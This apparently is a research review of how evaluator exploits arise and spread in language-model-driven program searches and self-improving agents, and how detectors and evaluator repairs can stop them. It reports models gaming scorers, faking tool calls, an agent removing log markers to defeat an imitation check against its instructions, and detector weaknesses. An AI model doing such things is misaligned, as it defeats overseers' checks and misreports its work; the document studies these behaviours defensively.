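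With random mutation, the success rate fell exponentially as the number of bugs rose, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five bugs. This is about what one would expect if each repair were fairly easy but all five had to happen at the same time. If each repair had an independent 1-in-10 chance, all five would occur together about once in 100,000 attempts.

A language model with 300 million parameters, tiny by current standards, fixed all five bugs. Its success rate fell only with the fifth bug. The number of wrong names made little difference, presumably because the model treated them as one mistake to correct throughout. In a second task, Lehman and colleagues changed one or both plus signs in a quadratic formula to minus signs. The second error greatly reduced the success rate of random mutation but did not affect the model's.

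The comparison favoured random mutation in some ways and the model in others. The random mutation operator could only swap one part of the program for another, which was exactly what the repairs required, and Lehman and colleagues tuned its mutation rate by hand. But the operator was simple, and genetic programming has more sophisticated ones. The model also had information that random mutation couldn't use. Its prompt included the message "Fixed bugs", and a comment in the code described what the function should return.

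Repairing a familiar function is also easier than finding a gap in a test. The experiment shows that a model can make several changes that work only together, but not how often it would do so to write an exploit.

### Exploits that use knowledge of the evaluator

Some exploits in recent runs needed both coordinated edits and knowledge of how programs are usually tested. In one task that Sakarvadia and colleagues used, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote algorithms for sending data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible. The researchers inspected the programs by hand and found that some did not work out a solution from the information supplied. One searched the code that was running it for functions that looked like part of the evaluator, then tried to score candidate answers with them and keep the best one.

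Such a program uses the evaluator as an oracle, meaning a source it can consult for the right answer. This is an exploit because the task was to write an algorithm that finds cheap routes by itself, and the scoring functions would not be available outside the test. The evaluator calculated the score as 1 / (1 + cost in dollars). The best programs that did not use the exploit scored about 0.01, a cost of $99, while those that used it typically scored above 0.015, a cost of less than about $66. Sakarvadia and colleagues later excluded results above 0.015, but they do not report how many programs had used the exploit.

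The exploit needs code that finds the scoring function, code that generates candidates, and code that scores them and returns the best. None of these parts would raise the score alone. A random mutation would also have to write each part from nothing. Even if the whole exploit needed only 20 symbols, each with 100 possibilities, the chance of writing them all correctly at random would be 1 in 10^40.

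The AlphaEvolve program that changed the meaning of "length" has a similar structure. It needed a new list type, a false definition of that type's length, and an answer that used the type. The first two parts don't affect the score without the third. Bäuerle and colleagues suggest that exploits in AlphaEvolve can be particularly ingenious because a language model writes the mutations. Their evidence for this example is one participant's account, which shows that such a search can produce an exploit like this but not how often it does.

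### Random mutation finds simple exploits

Exploits were common in evolutionary search long before language models wrote the mutations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes, drawn from 90 submissions, about evolving programs and simulated organisms that surprised their researchers. The anecdotes represent the work of more than 50 researchers.

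Two of their four categories cover exploits. In one, the score rewarded something different from what the experimenter wanted. In the other, evolution used a software or hardware bug that nobody had known about. Evolutionary search of this period typically created variation by randomly changing parts of a stored program or design, without any model of the evaluator, so finding an exploit did not require understanding it.

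Because the editors chose the most interesting stories, the collection can't be used to estimate how often exploits occurred. It also leaves out runs in which an exploit existed but random mutation never found it, since researchers would seldom have known about those.

In the scheduling example, an exploit can be as simple as changing one number. Suppose a correct scheduler contains a loop that goes through jobs 1 to 100. If a mutation changes 100 to 10, the program schedules only ten jobs and its score rises sharply. If each offspring had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing this edit, it would appear about ten times in 10,000 offspring, and the chance of never seeing it would be less than 1 in 20,000.

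Random edits are also much cheaper than calls to a large model. If a model wrote the same exploit in one edit out of 50 and random mutation produced it in one out of 1,000, a budget that covered either 500 model edits or 100,000 random ones would yield the exploit 10 times with the model and 100 times with random mutation. For simple exploits, random mutation could therefore find more in total, even though each random edit is much less likely to succeed.

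Language models can also find exploits without information about the evaluator. In the 2022 experiment with walking robots, the prompts to the model contained no information about the score. Some evolved robots still scored well by relying on chaotic movements that were very sensitive to starting conditions. Selection could build on these movements even if the model could not explain why they worked.

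### Can a model refuse or remove an exploit?

A language model can recognise an exploit as cheating, which random mutation cannot do. It might decline to write one, which would lower μ, or delete one it finds in a parent, which would lower q. Models could therefore make exploits rarer than random mutation would, even though they are much better at writing complicated ones.

There is good evidence that models can recognise exploits. AlphaEvolve's interface includes a critique agent, a model that examines an experiment's set-up before the run starts and warns of likely exploits. Its prompt lists patterns that AlphaEvolve's developers had already identified. Bäuerle and colleagues found it effective at spotting common problems, but exploits still often appeared during the runs. In Wang, Zhang and Shao's audit of self-improving agents, another model detected about three-quarters of the tampering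 the researchers had planted.

In both cases, however, someone asked the model to look for exploits. A model that writes offspring is usually told to raise the score, and its prompt presents an exploiting parent as a successful example. None of the studies described so far measured how often such a model refuses to write an exploit or removes an inherited one.

The instruction may therefore matter as much as the model's ability. A model that saw the job-dropping scheduler might well restore the missing jobs if it were told to fix bugs, but the same model might leave the line that drops jobs alone, or drop even more, if it were told to make the schedule faster. Random mutation would treat that line the same way under either instruction.

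Removal would also have to be frequent to overcome strong selection. Suppose q is 0.9 when the model ignores an exploit. If the model instead deletes it from half of the offspring that would have kept it, q falls to 0.45. An exploit with a reproductive advantage, w, of 2 would then have a qw of 0.9 and could no longer grow by inheritance. The first exploiting agent in the earlier DGM example had a w of 8.2, so its qw would still be 3.7. The model would have to delete the exploit from more than 86 per cent of those offspring to bring qw below 1.

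Selection also works against removal, because an offspring that loses the exploit usually scores lower and the search can return to its exploiting parent.

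## How far have exploits spread in recorded runs?

In October 2026, Oved and colleagues at IBM Research published an audit of 600 program searches. Exploits seldom won, but in the worst search one exploit accounted for more than a third of the programs produced. Other records cover single runs or small groups of runs, and most show which program won but not how many others had the same exploit.

### An audit of 600 searches

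Oved and colleagues replayed the logs of three search methods on five tasks. The methods were OpenEvolve, EvoX, which also evolves its own rule for choosing parents, and an adaptive method called AdaEvolve. GPT-5 mini wrote the programs. Each method ran 40 times on each task, for 200 iterations per run. This gave 120 runs, called seeds, and 24,000 programs per task.

To look for exploits, the team went through each seed's programs in order and re-ran a program only if its score would make it the new best. This took about six re-runs per seed instead of 200. It is a good way to find out whether an exploit got the top score in a seed, but it doesn't count exploiting programs that ranked lower.

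| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Seeds with such a program as their best | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 | AdaEvolve's advantage fell from 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Broadcast planning | A plan that delivered no data | 2 of 113 | Less than 0.1% |
| Broadcast planning | A plan that understated its own price | 2 of 113 | EvoX's advantage fell from 1.08 to 1.05 |
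| Server scheduling | A program that served 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | None, because the comparison already excluded these programs |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |

The advantage in the last column is the best score from evolution divided by the best score from programs the model wrote independently, using the same number of tokens for each. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve seemed five times as good as independent sampling, but almost all of that lead came from the exploit. OpenEvolve's advantage on the same task fell from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because its 40 winners scheduled every transaction.

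A schedule that takes time t scores 1,000,000 / (t + 1) on this task. Oved and colleagues report the times for each method's best program in an earlier paper that appears to use the same runs. EvoX's best program scheduled the full workload, took 227 units of time and scored 4,386. AdaEvolve's best scheduled only one transaction from each of three workloads, took 46 units and scored 21,277. OpenEvolve's best left out about 45 transactions from one workload, completed the other two and scored 4,973.

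Two of AdaEvolve's 40 seeds contained the one-transaction exploit and distorted its average. AdaEvolve averaged 4,766, ahead of EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. If both exploiting seeds scored 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

Server scheduling had by far the most exploits, and its scoring formula may explain why. The score adds the fraction of requests served to the reciprocal of the peak pressure on the servers' memory. Good programs score about 26, and the fraction served contributes at most 1 point. A program can therefore ignore nearly all requests and lose less than 4 per cent of its score, while serving fewer requests reduces the pressure on memory and so raises the rest of the score.

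The broadcast task shows that re-running a program can miss an exploit. Its simulator calculated the cost of a plan from connection data that the program submitted. The simulator could therefore report a fraction of the true cost for a plan that delivered everything, and a second run would give the same wrong figure. Oved and colleagues caught these plans only by comparing the submitted data with the real network.

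The two mathematical tasks served as controls because their evaluators check the programs' output themselves. The counts of zero on these tasks are weak evidence on their own. If exploits won 2.5 per cent of seeds, as they did on transaction scheduling, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 120 seeds.

### Discovery was the bottleneck

A one-transaction schedule scores almost five times as high as the best complete schedule, so it would become the best program in any seed that produced it. A seed's best program stays on record even if the search later loses its lineage. The 117 transaction-scheduling seeds with valid winners therefore almost certainly never produced this exploit. They may have produced weaker ones, such as a poor scheduler that dropped a few transactions and still scored below a program that scheduled them all.

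If every program had the same chance of introducing a winning exploit, 3 seeds in 120 would correspond to about one invention per 8,000 programs, and the 22 in 120 for server scheduling to about one per 1,000. These rough rates are the closest available estimates of μ for an archive that doesn't yet contain the exploit, though they leave out exploits too weak to win.

On transaction scheduling, exploits came to fill the whole upper part of the archive in all three affected seeds, so Oved and colleagues dropped those seeds from the corrected comparison. In the worst seed, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of the seed's candidates had the same score as that exploit.

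Exploits held the top 69 places because programs with the highest score always rank first, however many there are. Exploits' share of the candidates is more informative because it shows that the search kept producing the exploit after finding it, while the other 117 seeds failed to find it in about 23,400 attempts. On this task, the main obstacle was finding the exploit. With only three affected seeds, though, it is hard to say how often a newly found exploit would spread as far.

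The exploit also seems to have appeared early. Oved and colleagues calculated which combination of seeds and iterations gave each method its best expected score. For AdaEvolve on this task, the best combination was 38 seeds of 40 iterations, so at least one seed, and probably both, had reached the top score of 21,277 by iteration 40. That would leave 160 iterations for the exploit to spread.

A rerun with Gemini 2.5 Flash produced no exploits on transaction scheduling. All 118 winners that Oved and colleagues report placed every transaction. Gemini may be less likely than GPT-5 mini to write programs that drop transactions, but the difference could also be chance. If three exploits were distributed at random among the 238 seeds from both models, all three would fall in GPT-5 mini's runs 13 per cent of the time. On broadcast planning, three of Gemini's winners misreported their price, compared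 with two of GPT-5 mini's.

Because exploits are rare in any one seed, short studies can report few of them even when longer searches would often find them. According to Oved and colleagues, papers usually report one seed per method, and sometimes up to three. If each seed has a 2.5 per cent chance of producing an exploiting winner, three seeds would include one only 7 per cent of the time. Forty seeds would include one 64 per cent of the time, and a researcher who kept only the best result would probably report the exploit.

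### Descent or repeated invention?

The 69 exploiting programs may all descend from one ancestor, or the model may have written the exploit many times. The counts don't show which happened, because Oved and colleagues don't report each program's parent or the other programs in its prompt. The programs' identical behaviour doesn't show it either. A schedule needs at least one transaction to do any work, so separate inventions could easily converge on the same result.

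At the other seeds' rate of one invention per 8,000 programs, a seed of 200 programs would contain 0.025 inventions on average, so 69 unrelated inventions are practically impossible. But the rate may have been much higher in this seed, because its honest programs might already have contained a filter that a small edit could turn into the exploit. And once a program with the exploit led the archive, it could appear in prompts for honest parents, and the model could copy it from there.

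The share of offspring that exploit still gives some information about transmission, because it always lies between the retention rate, q, and the invention rate, μ. If the share exceeds a third over a run, q and μ can't both have stayed below a third. Since μ was tiny before the exploit appeared, the exploit must have passed between programs fairly reliably, through the parent's code or through other examples in the prompt. This minimum comes from one extreme seed, so it isn't an estimate for program searches in general.

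If all 69 programs came from a single ancestor, the model of an archive that keeps everything also gives a minimum for the growth factor, qw. If the first one appeared at iteration 40, the archive grew fivefold while the exploit went from 1 program to 69, which on average requires a qw of at least 2.6. If it appeared at iteration 10, the minimum is 1.4. Both minimums are above the growth threshold, but they assume a single origin.

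### The control without evolution

The 8,000 independent programs for each task could be used to estimate how often exploits arise when programs cannot inherit them. Oved and colleagues scored these programs with the same evaluator and audited them with the same code as the evolved programs, but they do not report how many contained exploits.

In transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's score of 21,277 was 5.06 times the result from independent sampling, so the best independent program scored about 4,200. That is slightly below the score of the best complete schedule from evolution and far below that of the one-transaction exploit. Either none of the independent programs used that exploit, or the audit had already removed those that did from the comparison.

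Finding no such exploit among the 8,000 independent programs would not show that evolution makes invention more likely. At the rate estimated from the evolutionary runs, a sample that size would contain about one on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. Server scheduling would be a much better test. At one invention per 1,000 programs, the sample should contain about eight exploits, so finding none would be very unlikely unless independent sampling produced them at a lower rate. The logs already record how many requests each of these programs served, so the exploits could be counted without rerunning anything.

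### A perfect score in the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in their evolving agents, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. This can produce fake test logs like the one Sakana AI reported. In a separate experiment, they ran the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) for 150 iterations to see whether it could solve this problem.

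Each agent ran on only three SWE-bench tasks, because an agent that faked tool use on one task was likely to do so on others. The agent's code added markers to its log whenever a tool really ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. On each task, an agent could earn one point for avoiding imitations. If there were none, it could earn up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

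Agent 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result. Its ancestors had improved the logging and then tried several remedies, including one that deleted a fake tool call from the text when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues judged that Agent 96 partly solved the problem without an exploit. This remedy is fairly hard to distinguish from an exploit, because deleting a fake call can stop the agent from relying on it but also removes the evidence used by the check.

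Agent 114 reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications to the original agent. The second replaced the marked log entries with entries in a different format, labeled in a comment as a "structured format". The agent had instructions not to change the markers. Without the markers, the check couldn't detect an imitation, although the model could still produce one.

The code change that disabled the check is on record, which is direct evidence of invention. There is little evidence about spread, because Zhang and colleagues trace agent 114's ancestors but don't describe any descendants. The agent's number suggests that it appeared around iteration 114, which would leave at most 36 more iterations in which it could have become a parent.

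It is also unclear whether the DGM's ban on perfect scorers applied. The DGM normally excludes agents that score 1, the usual maximum, from selection, and the experiment changed only the number of tasks and the scoring function. If the search halved the new scores to fit the old scale, agent 114 was ineligible and had no offspring. If it left the scores unchanged and excluded agents scoring 1 or more, agent 96 was ineligible too. If it moved or dropped the limit, scores of 1.67 and 2.0 would have had practically equal weight on the selection curve. Agent 114 would not have had a meaningful advantage over agent 96 in any of these cases.

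While the agents modified themselves, they couldn't see the functions that checked for imitations. Zhang and colleagues report that exploits were more frequent when the functions were visible, but they give no rates. How often agents invent exploits therefore seems to depend on how much they know about the test as well as on how easy the test is to exploit.

Results from the main DGM experiments suggest that exploits specific to one benchmark did not produce most of the agents' improvement. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9 per cent of the tasks in Polyglot, a different benchmark, compared with 14.2 per cent for the original agent. The best agent from the Polyglot run solved 24.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the original agent. A trick that depended on the details of one benchmark's tests would probably not help on the other.

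Wang, Zhang and Shao could still be right to suspect tampering in most DGM iterations, because tampering can persist in a lineage without causing most of its gains.

### Two failures in a search for memory policies

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploit that won several runs of OpenEvolve. A language model stores numbers called keys and values for every token, or piece of text, in its prompt. This store, the KV cache, can take up a lot of memory. The search evolved policies for choosing which tokens to discard, and scored them by how well a model could still answer questions about long texts.

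In one experiment, Poudel and colleagues ran four searches of 500 iterations each from a simple starting policy. They later ran a full test in which each policy was supposed to discard 88 per cent of the tokens. The winning policies from two of the searches scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 the model scored with no tokens discarded. This made the researchers suspicious, so they inspected the tokens and found that both policies had kept all of them.

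The language model created the exploit by deleting five characters, `[-k:]`. The original code sorted the tokens so that the most important ones came last, then used this expression to select only those. Without it, the function returned the whole list, and the evaluator did not check the list's length. Random mutation could also have found this exploit, and the model may have deleted the expression by mistake.

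After the team restored the missing expression, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best policy from the wider project scored 84.6. With the exploit in place, the policy kept every token regardless of its rank, so the rule for ranking tokens had no effect on the score and selection could no longer improve it. But the score of 27.0 does not show that the rule got worse after the exploit appeared, because the other two searches, which had no reported exploit, reached only 28.9 and 20.6.

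The second failure occurred in a run of 1,500 iterations. At iteration 1,073, the best program was a legitimate policy that scored 90.5 and 90.7 on the two stages of testing. By iteration 1,264, a program from a different lineage led with 96.1 and 95.6. It was missing the same five-character expression, this time from a part of the file that the search was not supposed to change. The search did not retain the legitimate policy. Poudel and colleagues attribute both failures to a missing check on the output, although their listed settings for this run also include a rule on the number of tokens kept.

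This gives a time course for the winning program but not for the exploit's share of the archive. The search combined the two stages into a fitness of about 0.91 for the honest policy and 0.96 for the exploiting one. The effect of this gap on the choice of parents is uncertain because the paper describes the choice in two ways. In the text, the search uses a form of Boltzmann selection on a mixture of fitness and recency. If the temperature was 1, the gap in fitness alone would give the exploit a w of about 1.04. In the pseudocode, the search edits the highest-scoring program on the chosen island, which would give the exploit every parent slot there.

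The exploit could also have spread by replacing other programs in each island's niche grid. If parent selection worked as in the first description, this would probably have mattered more than the small value of w.

The exploit won three of these five runs, which totaled 3,500 iterations. That is about one winning exploit per 1,200 iterations, similar to the estimate for server scheduling. The usual rate may be lower, because the project also included several shorter runs with no reported exploit.

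### What the studies measured

Poudel and colleagues tracked a legitimate feature, not an exploit, through whole archives. They analysed the code of 621 programs from 13 runs and calculated how much weight each program gave to three useful signals about the tokens. In every run, the average weight on those signals rose from the first generation to the last, by between 10 and 85 percentage points. The same method could track an exploit if someone tested each archived program for it and recorded the program's generation.

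The studies described here measured different aspects of how exploits spread. The final winners show whether an exploit reached the top, and the share of the archive that contains it shows how common it became. Lineages help distinguish candidates that inherited the exploit from those that arrived at it independently, and a time course shows how quickly it spread. None of the studies reports all four measures for the same exploit.

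| Study and runs | Final winners | Archive share | Lineage | Time course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oved and colleagues, transaction scheduling | 3 of 120 seeds | Over a third of candidates in the worst seed | Not reported | Exploit found early in AdaEvolve; no record of its share over time |
| Oved and colleagues, server scheduling | 22 of 120 seeds before exclusion | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
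| Oved and colleagues, broadcast planning | 2 of 113 seeds for each of two faults | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues, tool-use run | Highest-scoring agent | Not reported | Two modifications from the original agent; descendants not described | Agent 114 in a run of 150 iterations |
| Poudel and colleagues, four runs of 500 iterations | 2 of 4 runs | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
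| Poudel and colleagues, run of 1,500 iterations | Best program at iteration 1,264 | Not reported | Different lineage from the earlier honest leader | Honest leader at iteration 1,073, exploit in the lead by 1,264 |
| Wang, Zhang and Shao, DGM runs | Not the focus of the audit | Not reported | Average of 3.5 active findings in the best agent's ancestry | Some tampering from the first ten iterations lasted to the end |

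## What stops an exploit from spreading?

A countermeasure can lower an exploit's reproductive advantage (w), its retention rate (q) or its invention rate (μ). Detecting exploiting programs and keeping them from becoming parents lowers w, as does repairing the evaluator so that it no longer rewards the exploit. Restoring protected code after each edit lowers q. Hiding the evaluator from the language model lowers μ. Only lowering w or q can bring qw below the growth threshold of 1. Lowering μ delays an exploit's first appearance but does not slow one already in the archive.

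### How much a detector has to catch

Suppose a detector inspects every new program and bars a fraction d of the exploiting ones from becoming parents. Barred programs hold no tickets in the parent lottery and the others still hold w each, so an exploiting program holds w(1 − d) on average. While the exploit is rare, it grows by inheritance only if

q × w × (1 − d) > 1

When w is 4 and q is 0.9, the detector must catch more than 72 per cent of exploiting programs to stop this growth. Stronger selection raises that threshold. It is 86 per cent when w is 8.2, as for the first exploiting agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine example, and 99.7 per cent when w is 400.

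False alarms help an exploit spread, because they take tickets away from honest programs. If the detector wrongly bars a fraction f of those programs, it multiplies w by (1 − d)/(1 − f). With Wang, Zhang and Shao's auditor (d = 0.749, f = 0.063), an exploit with a w of 4 and a q of 0.9 would have a growth factor of 0.96, just below the threshold. With a w of 8.2 and the same q, its growth factor would be about 2.

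A detector helps exploits spread if it flags honest programs more often than exploiting ones. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model had to recognise reward hacking from the task description, the result and a transcript of what the agent did. It missed 65 per cent of the real cases and flagged 62.5 per cent of the legitimate runs. A search that barred programs at these rates would raise w from 4 to 6.9. The model could not tell from the transcript how the grader worked or whether an attempted trick affected the score. A detector in program search should do better, because it can read the whole program and possibly the evaluator as well.

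*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports better results on 517 human-checked transcripts. GPT-5.2 detected 45 per cent of the exploits when it saw transcripts one at a time and 63 per cent when it could compare several. Both figures are below 72 per cent, though newer models may exceed that. The benefit of comparison is encouraging for program search, where a detector could compare each program with its parent and siblings.

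The threshold assumes that the detector is equally likely to catch every exploiting offspring. But the offspring of a program it missed inherit the code it missed, so it may miss them too. A detector might recognise four kinds of exploit out of five and always miss the fifth. If the five are equally common, it catches 80 per cent of exploits, which looks sufficient, yet the fifth kind still multiplies by 3.6 per generation. The threshold therefore applies to the catch rate among offspring of programs the detector has already missed.

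Repeating a check does not help when every run misses the same things. In the *BenchShield* test, the model judged each transcript three times, and its majority verdicts were about as inaccurate as its single verdicts.

### Vesper's second agent

Vesper, the system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (May 2026), checks for exploits during the search. Coding agents write the programs. After a program passes evaluation, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs flagged as exploits can't become parents.

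The experiments used a single task: fit 26 circles into a unit square without overlap and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached a sum of 2.6358. Each version of Vesper ran twice with a budget of 40 million tokens. In some versions, the agents could search a database of earlier attempts. In the results below, gpt-5.2-codex wrote the programs and a cheaper model, gpt-5.1-codex-mini, was the detector.

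| Version | Programs per run | Share flagged | Highest raw score | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| Detector off | 452 | – | Above 10^10 | 2.63599 |
| Detector on, with database | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63110 |
| Detector off, with database | 742 | – | Above 10^10 | 2.63599 |

No packing can score above 10^10, so the detector removed the most blatant exploits, but it did not lead to better packings. The best valid score was the same with and without it in one comparison and lower with it in the other, although *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* concludes that detection helped this model. In the versions without a detector, the researchers discarded scores above 3 before reporting the best result.

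The search did surprisingly well without the detector, given that Vesper's selection rule strongly favours a leading exploit. Vesper draws 70 per cent of parents from the top fifth of an island and the rest from the other programs. On a full island of five, the leader therefore has a w of 9.3, and with a q of 0.9 the detector would have to catch 88 per cent of its exploiting offspring to stop the exploit from spreading. One possible explanation is that exploits had not yet spread when Vesper matched the best human result, after about a tenth of its token budget.

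The versions with a detector produced about a quarter fewer programs from the same budget. This gives only a rough estimate of how much of the budget the detector used, because its tokens are not listed separately and each version ran only twice. When gpt-5.1-codex-mini wrote the programs, the detector flagged none of them, and the best scores were lower with it than without it.

The results include no error rates for the detector. The top scores are plausible, so no blatant exploit got past it, but a program whose circles overlapped very slightly might score 2.637 and pass for a new record.

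The flagged programs also give a rough estimate of μ. If a detector caught every exploit and nothing else, no exploiting program would have offspring, so every flagged program would contain a newly invented exploit. Under that assumption, μ was between 8 and 17 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent for server scheduling in the IBM audit.

Barring programs with an exploit from becoming parents doesn't stop the language model from inventing an exploit when it rewrites a clean parent. If it does so 10 per cent of the time (μ = 0.1), then 10 per cent of new programs will have an exploit even with a perfect detector. With a detector that catches 80 per cent of programs with an exploit, the share is about 32 per cent if undetected ones are four times as likely as clean programs to be chosen as parents (w = 4) and pass the exploit to 90 per cent of their children (q = 0.9). This happens even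 though the growth factor is only 0.72, which means the exploit would die out if it spread only by inheritance.

### Repairing the evaluator

Fixing the evaluator affects every copy of an exploit at once, unlike using a detector. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, the official guidance for AlphaEvolve, begins with three risks.

One problem arises when the score is a weighted sum of several parts. The search may improve one part and neglect the others, so the guidance recommends lowering the improved part's weight, which may take two or three trial runs to get right. A second problem is that a penalty for breaking a rule may be too small to matter. Users should raise it substantially and, if that fails, state in the problem description that solutions that break the rule are invalid whatever their score.

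The penalty may have to be very large. A deduction of 0.3 points per missing job would still leave the scheduler that drops 90 jobs with 23 points, against 5 for one without the exploit. Rejecting the program outright avoids having to choose a penalty size. Poudel and colleagues did this after evolved memory policies kept every token. Their repaired evaluator requires a policy that picks individual tokens to return exactly the permitted number, and it treats any other result as invalid instead of giving it a low score.

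The third risk is that a program finds inputs that make the evaluator return a falsely high score, for example through rounding errors or leaked test data. Google Cloud recommends using fixed random seeds, so that every program faces the same test, and then checking the winners on held-out data. With fixed seeds, a program that happens to suit that test passes the advantage to its offspring, and the search can keep improving the fit. The held-out data are needed to reveal this.

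The guidance also lists general checks. It advises users to reject programs that contain certain Python modules and functions, such as `sys`, `inspect` and `getattr`, and to confirm that an edit has not altered protected code. It also advises them to run each program twice to see whether the output is the same, and to be suspicious of one that finishes within microseconds, because it has probably stored the answer. It recommends keeping the scoring code in a separate file that the model cannot see.

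The following table compares these checks with exploits from recorded runs. The verdicts are inferences from descriptions of the exploits, not test results.

| Exploit | Would the general checks catch it? |
|---|---|
| Schedule that leaves out most transactions | No, because the evaluator has to count the transactions |
| Memory policy that keeps every token, through an edit to its own code | No, because the evaluator has to count the tokens |
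| The same policy, through an edit to protected code | Yes, by comparing the protected code with the original |
| Program that finds the evaluator's scoring functions while it runs | Probably, because such a search usually needs a banned function |
| List type that reports a false length | Probably not, because defining a new type needs no banned function |

The general checks work best against programs that interfere with code outside the task. Catching programs that skip part of the work requires a check designed for that task. Oved and colleagues note that a sound evaluator for transaction scheduling would check that every transaction is included. But a benchmark can keep a known flaw because fixing it would make old and new results hard to compare. Oved and colleagues kept the official evaluator in their first paper on these runs for this reason.

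Some flaws in evaluators come from approximations. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit evaluators that tested a condition, such as positivity, only at separate points. A function can be positive at 1,000 tested points and negative between them. Georgiev and colleagues also mention exploits of evaluators that relied on answers from cheap language models.

The timing of a check also matters. A filter applied after the run protects anyone who uses the winning program, but the exploit keeps its full advantage during the search. Oved and colleagues filtered the server-scheduling results this way, and report that without the filter all three search methods would have returned an invalid program as their best.

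A repair during a run also requires new scores for the whole archive. Otherwise, the job-dropping scheduler would keep its old score of 50, and the search would go on choosing it as a parent even though offspring that inherit the exploit now fail.

### When someone keeps closing loopholes

A repaired evaluator may have other flaws. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated repairs in 72 simulated institutions, 32 of them based on real regulations with known loopholes. A language model writes strategies in ordinary prose, and a simulator scores them under the institution's rules. After each successful exploit, another model writes a rule against it, called a patch. Strategies that violate a patch earn nothing.

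An adaptation of EvoPrompt, an evolutionary technique for improving prompts, chooses two parent strategies with probability proportional to their scores, has a model combine and modify them, and keeps the highest-scoring strategies. In the 32 institutions based on real regulations, the evolved strategies exploited 53 per cent of the loopholes that regulators later closed. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model's weights on the scores, exploited 61 per cent.

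Liu and colleagues then pooled the strategies from all methods and patched them over five rounds. Each round closed the most common loophole among the remaining strategies, and a model judged which strategies still worked. Many evolved strategies failed quickly, while those from reinforcement learning lasted much longer. But when loopholes were considered individually, those from the two methods needed about the same number of separate patches on average.

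Common ancestry could explain the difference. If many evolved strategies had inherited the same loophole in different wording, one patch would eliminate them all. The test may also have favoured reinforcement learning, because patching the most common loophole first eliminates more strategies when a method keeps producing the same one. A model judge also rated the evolved strategies less feasible, at 1.9 out of 4 compared with 2.8, so some may have been weak before any patching.

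The strategies could not change between rounds, so this test cannot show whether a search would find a way around the patches. Longer training runs suggest that it might. In each of five institutions, 100 iterations of reinforcement learning found between 12 and 65 loopholes. Later strategies often kept the old mechanism but complied with the wording of the patches. These runs changed the model's weights, so a search that keeps its model fixed, as AlphaEvolve does, might adapt less.

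The same can happen in the scheduling example. If the engineer checks only that all 100 jobs appear in the schedule, a program could list every job and cancel 90 of them after one second. A check that every job has finished would close both loopholes.

### Lowering retention and invention

A search can lower q to zero for exploits in protected code by restoring that code's original text before each evaluation. For the memory policy whose exploit was a change to protected code, this would have removed the exploit and kept any real improvement elsewhere in the program.

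The best evidence on how exploits are invented comes from comparing Vesper with OpenEvolve. Both used gpt-5.2-codex on the circle problem without a detector. OpenEvolve's highest raw score was an ordinary 2.541, from about 1,500 programs per run, while Vesper's was above 10^10. OpenEvolve calls the model once per program and gives it no access to files, whereas Vesper's agents work in a folder that includes the evaluation code. Vesper's agents also reason for longer and test their own programs, so file access may not be the only cause of the difference.

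Knowing where the evaluator is does not always lead to an exploit. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) returned error messages from failed programs to the model, and 120 of 131 failed evaluations exposed the evaluator's location on disk. An audit of all 90 runs found no program that used the location or read the hidden test cases, though this result is still compatible with a true rate of about one run in 30. In two runs, models deliberately made programs fail so that the error messages would return computed values, but these included none of the hidden data. The researchers later restricted this feedback.

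### A lineage in which exploits became rarer

Selection does not always make exploits more common. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that repeatedly rewrites the code of an agent that does machine-learning research. Each new agent works on a fixed set of tasks and sees one set of scores while it works, but it replaces the current best agent only if it scores higher on private data. In an eight-day run, AIDE² accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites.

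The researchers then tested three agents from this lineage on a kind of task that had not been used in selection. Each agent had to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one step of a computation on a graphics chip. The agents saw how fast a kernel ran by itself, and the researchers measured how much of the speedup remained when the kernel ran inside a program that trained a neural network. There were 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program. The researchers counted a pair as an exploit if the kernel ran more than 2 per cent faster by itself but crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup.

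| Agent | Pairs with an exploit | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 21 of 38 | 55% |
| Best agent after 47 rewrites | 15 of 38 | 39% |
| Best agent after 85 rewrites | 12 of 38 | 32% |
| Human-designed agent | 15 of 38 | 39% |

Srikanth and colleagues do not identify which rewrites caused the decline. One possible cause is the private grade, because a trick that raises only the scores an agent can see doesn't help it get selected. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the visible scores. A search that used those scores might have accepted them. Some of these rewrites may have done badly on the private data by chance, so they can't all be counted as exploits.

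A change in how the agents search could also have contributed. The starting agent always builds on its highest-scoring solution, so an exploit that scores highest becomes the parent of every new solution. The final agent divides its effort among several strategies, so an exploit in one of them takes over less easily.

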